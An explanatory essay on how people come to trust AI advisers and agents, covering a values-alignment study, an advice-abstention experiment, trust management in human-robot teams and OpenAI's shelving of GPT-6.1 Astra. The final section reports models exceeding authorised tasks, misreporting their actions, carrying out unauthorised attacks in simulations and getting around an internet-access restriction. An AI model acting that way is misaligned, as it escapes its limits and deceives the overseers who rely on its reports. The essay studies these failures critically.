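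People don't always prefer an adviser who reaches the same conclusion they do. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, 121 participants filled in a questionnaire about their values and then read three AI advisers' replies to each of eight everyday dilemmas. For example, a parent who cares most about the people close to her might be deciding whether to accept a promotion. One adviser tells her to decline because being present for her children is how she cares for them. Another also tells her to decline, but because it keeps her free for a bigger offer later. The third tells her to accept because the money will help her care for the children.

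Participants most often wanted to consult the adviser that shared their values but recommended the opposite choice. They picked it 40% of the time, about 10 points more often than the one that gave the answer they favoured for the wrong reasons. This makes some sense, because an adviser that shares their values but reaches a different conclusion may have noticed something useful, while one that gets the right answer for an unrelated reason may well give a bad one next time.

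Their preferences changed when the AI would do more than advise. In new tasks, the preference shifted by about 13 points towards the adviser that shared both the reasons and the conclusion. Participants wanted none of the three advisers in 12% of choices when they would only consult the AI, but in 38% when it would act on its own. The tasks were hypothetical, and the researchers inferred each person's favoured decision from the questionnaire. But the increase is large, and it suggests that someone who trusts an AI to advise her has not necessarily agreed to let it act for her.

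### Saying nothing, admitting doubt and explaining mistakes

An AI system may keep people's trust by giving advice less often. Wolczynski and colleagues tested this with 455 people who each made eight personal finance decisions, such as choosing an investment or a credit card. Participants gave an answer, saw the AI's advice and could then change their answer. One group received advice on every decision. The other group saw "No advice available" on two of the first six decisions and was told that the AI gave advice only when it judged that advice to be beneficial. The researchers then compared how often the groups accepted advice on the last two decisions, where the AI advised everyone.

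| Participants | Accepted advice when the AI always advised | Accepted advice when the AI sometimes abstained |
|---|---|---|
| High opinion of their own financial skill | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| The rest | 73.4% | 68.1% |

The first row covers the 115 participants, about a quarter of the total, who rated their own skill highest. The small fall among the rest could have been chance, but the difference between the two groups' responses was statistically significant. The gain and the loss nearly cancel when averaged over all participants, so a company that looked only at the overall acceptance rate would have concluded that abstaining had no effect.

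In a study by Wolczynski and colleagues, confident users' acceptance of advice declined over the session when the AI always advised, although the advice was never wrong. Trust can therefore decline without any mistake by the AI. Wolczynski and colleagues suggest that confident users get tired of comparing advice with their own judgement, and that an AI that sometimes stays silent gives them a rest.

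The group that always received advice also had reason to be annoyed. Each decision had two equally good answers, and on two of the first six decisions, the AI recommended one good answer to people in this group even if they had already chosen the other. Some of the difference may therefore come from these needless objections rather than a preference for silence. Because decisions had two good answers, some of the extra acceptance on the last two also just replaced one good answer with another. However, an exploratory analysis suggested that the confident users also accepted more advice that would improve their decisions.

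The AI withheld advice at random, but participants believed it was choosing when to speak, and the confident ones trusted it more as a result. Abstaining can therefore raise trust without improving the advice, and a vendor could exploit this. Abstention deserves more trust only if the system stays silent on the cases it would have got wrong. Checking this requires a record of what it would have said.

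Wolczynski and colleagues cite research in which refusals for safety reasons frustrated users. They also cite research in which people looking up facts were less likely to over-rely on a system that expressed uncertainty in the first person. When a system admits doubt about a particular answer, people trust that answer less, as they should, and the admission may protect the system's reputation for its other answers.

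None of this repairs trust after a mistake, because the participants in the abstention experiment never saw one. An apology may make a user feel better about the system, but it gives her no information about whether the mistake will happen again. A correct explanation can. Suppose a program is right on 90% of scans from a hospital's new scanners, which produce three quarters of its scans, and on 50% of those from an old one. Overall it is right 80% of the time. A doctor who is right on 70% of both kinds sees it make a bad mistake. If she gives up on it, her accuracy falls back to 70%. If she learns that the old scanner is the problem, she can follow the program on the new scanners and rely on herself for the rest, for an accuracy of

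0.75 × 90% + 0.25 × 70% = 85%.

A false explanation can do harm. If the program's explanation named something unrelated to its errors, and she stopped following it on an unrelated quarter of the scans, the pair would be right 77.5% of the time. That is worse than if she always followed the program, but she might trust it more than before because the explanation sounded convincing. Developers should test an explanation against other cases before using it to regain people's trust, though fixing the fault is better still.

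### Enough trust for the task

In *Active Trust Management for Successful Human-Robot Teaming*, Webb and Hunt (2026) argue that research has focused too much on repairing trust after something goes wrong. They study teams of people and robots in dangerous work, such as searching a damaged building. The level of trust in such a team changes throughout a mission, as does the level the work requires. They would aim for enough trust for the task rather than as much as possible.

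A team can build trust, for instance by training people in advance on what a robot can do and where it is likely to fail. The team can also reduce trust when the robot's abilities are a poor match for the task, or change the arrangement so the task requires less trust, usually by giving a person more control. For example, a robot might search rooms by itself but let a person decide whether it should continue the search or help a civilian get out.

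The more control people have over a robot, the less they need to trust it. Suppose a robot's decision is worth +4 if it is right and −50 if it is wrong. Letting the robot decide alone is better than doing nothing only if it is right more than 50/54, or about 93%, of the time. If a supervisor can prevent the harm from 80% of its wrong decisions and never stops a right one, a wrong decision is then worth −10 on average, and the robot needs to be right only more than 10/14, or about 71%, of the time. A robot that is right 80% of the time is therefore worth using only with the supervisor. A team could add the supervisor without persuading anyone to trust the robot more.

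Webb and Hunt propose that robots estimate people's trust during a mission and adapt their behaviour to it. Possible signs of trust include where people look and how closely they move in step with the robots. The framework is untested. A robot designed to raise these measurements when they are low could learn to appear trustworthy without becoming more reliable, much as a language model can gain trust by agreeing with people. Designers would need to compare people's trust with the robot's record and be as ready to lower trust as to raise it.

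### A model that OpenAI held back

People who let a model act for them depend on it to stay within its instructions and report truthfully what it has done. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model fell short on both. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that during OpenAI's own testing the model tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking back, and sometimes didn't accurately disclose its actions. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* describes a trade-off behind the problem. OpenAI wanted a model that didn't give up on hard tasks, but a more persistent model was also more likely to do something unauthorised.

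The previous version had seemed to handle this well. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a test of whether models go beyond their authorised target when a task is difficult or impossible. GPT-6 Astra never did, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, did so 48% of the time. But Mint reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found GPT-6 Astra more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks in simulations. A perfect score on one test was therefore a poor basis for trusting the model in other situations, and it didn't carry over to the next version.

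OpenAI announced a replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November 2026, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). The company says the model's slides, documents and spreadsheets follow the user's directions more closely, which is a narrower claim than saying the model stays within its authority when it acts. OpenAI had also paused training of its most capable models after a different model got around a restriction on its internet access. It resumed only after cutting off the models' internet access. This reduces the trust required in the way Webb and Hunt describe, because a model that ignores its limits can then do less damage.

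Inaccurate reporting is harder to contain. Suppose a model goes beyond its instructions in 4 of every 100 tasks and conceals half of these cases. Users who rely on its reports will know of only 2. If a new version goes beyond its instructions just as often but conceals three quarters of the cases, users will know of only 1 and think the model has improved. Users and developers therefore need a record of the model's actions that the model doesn't write.
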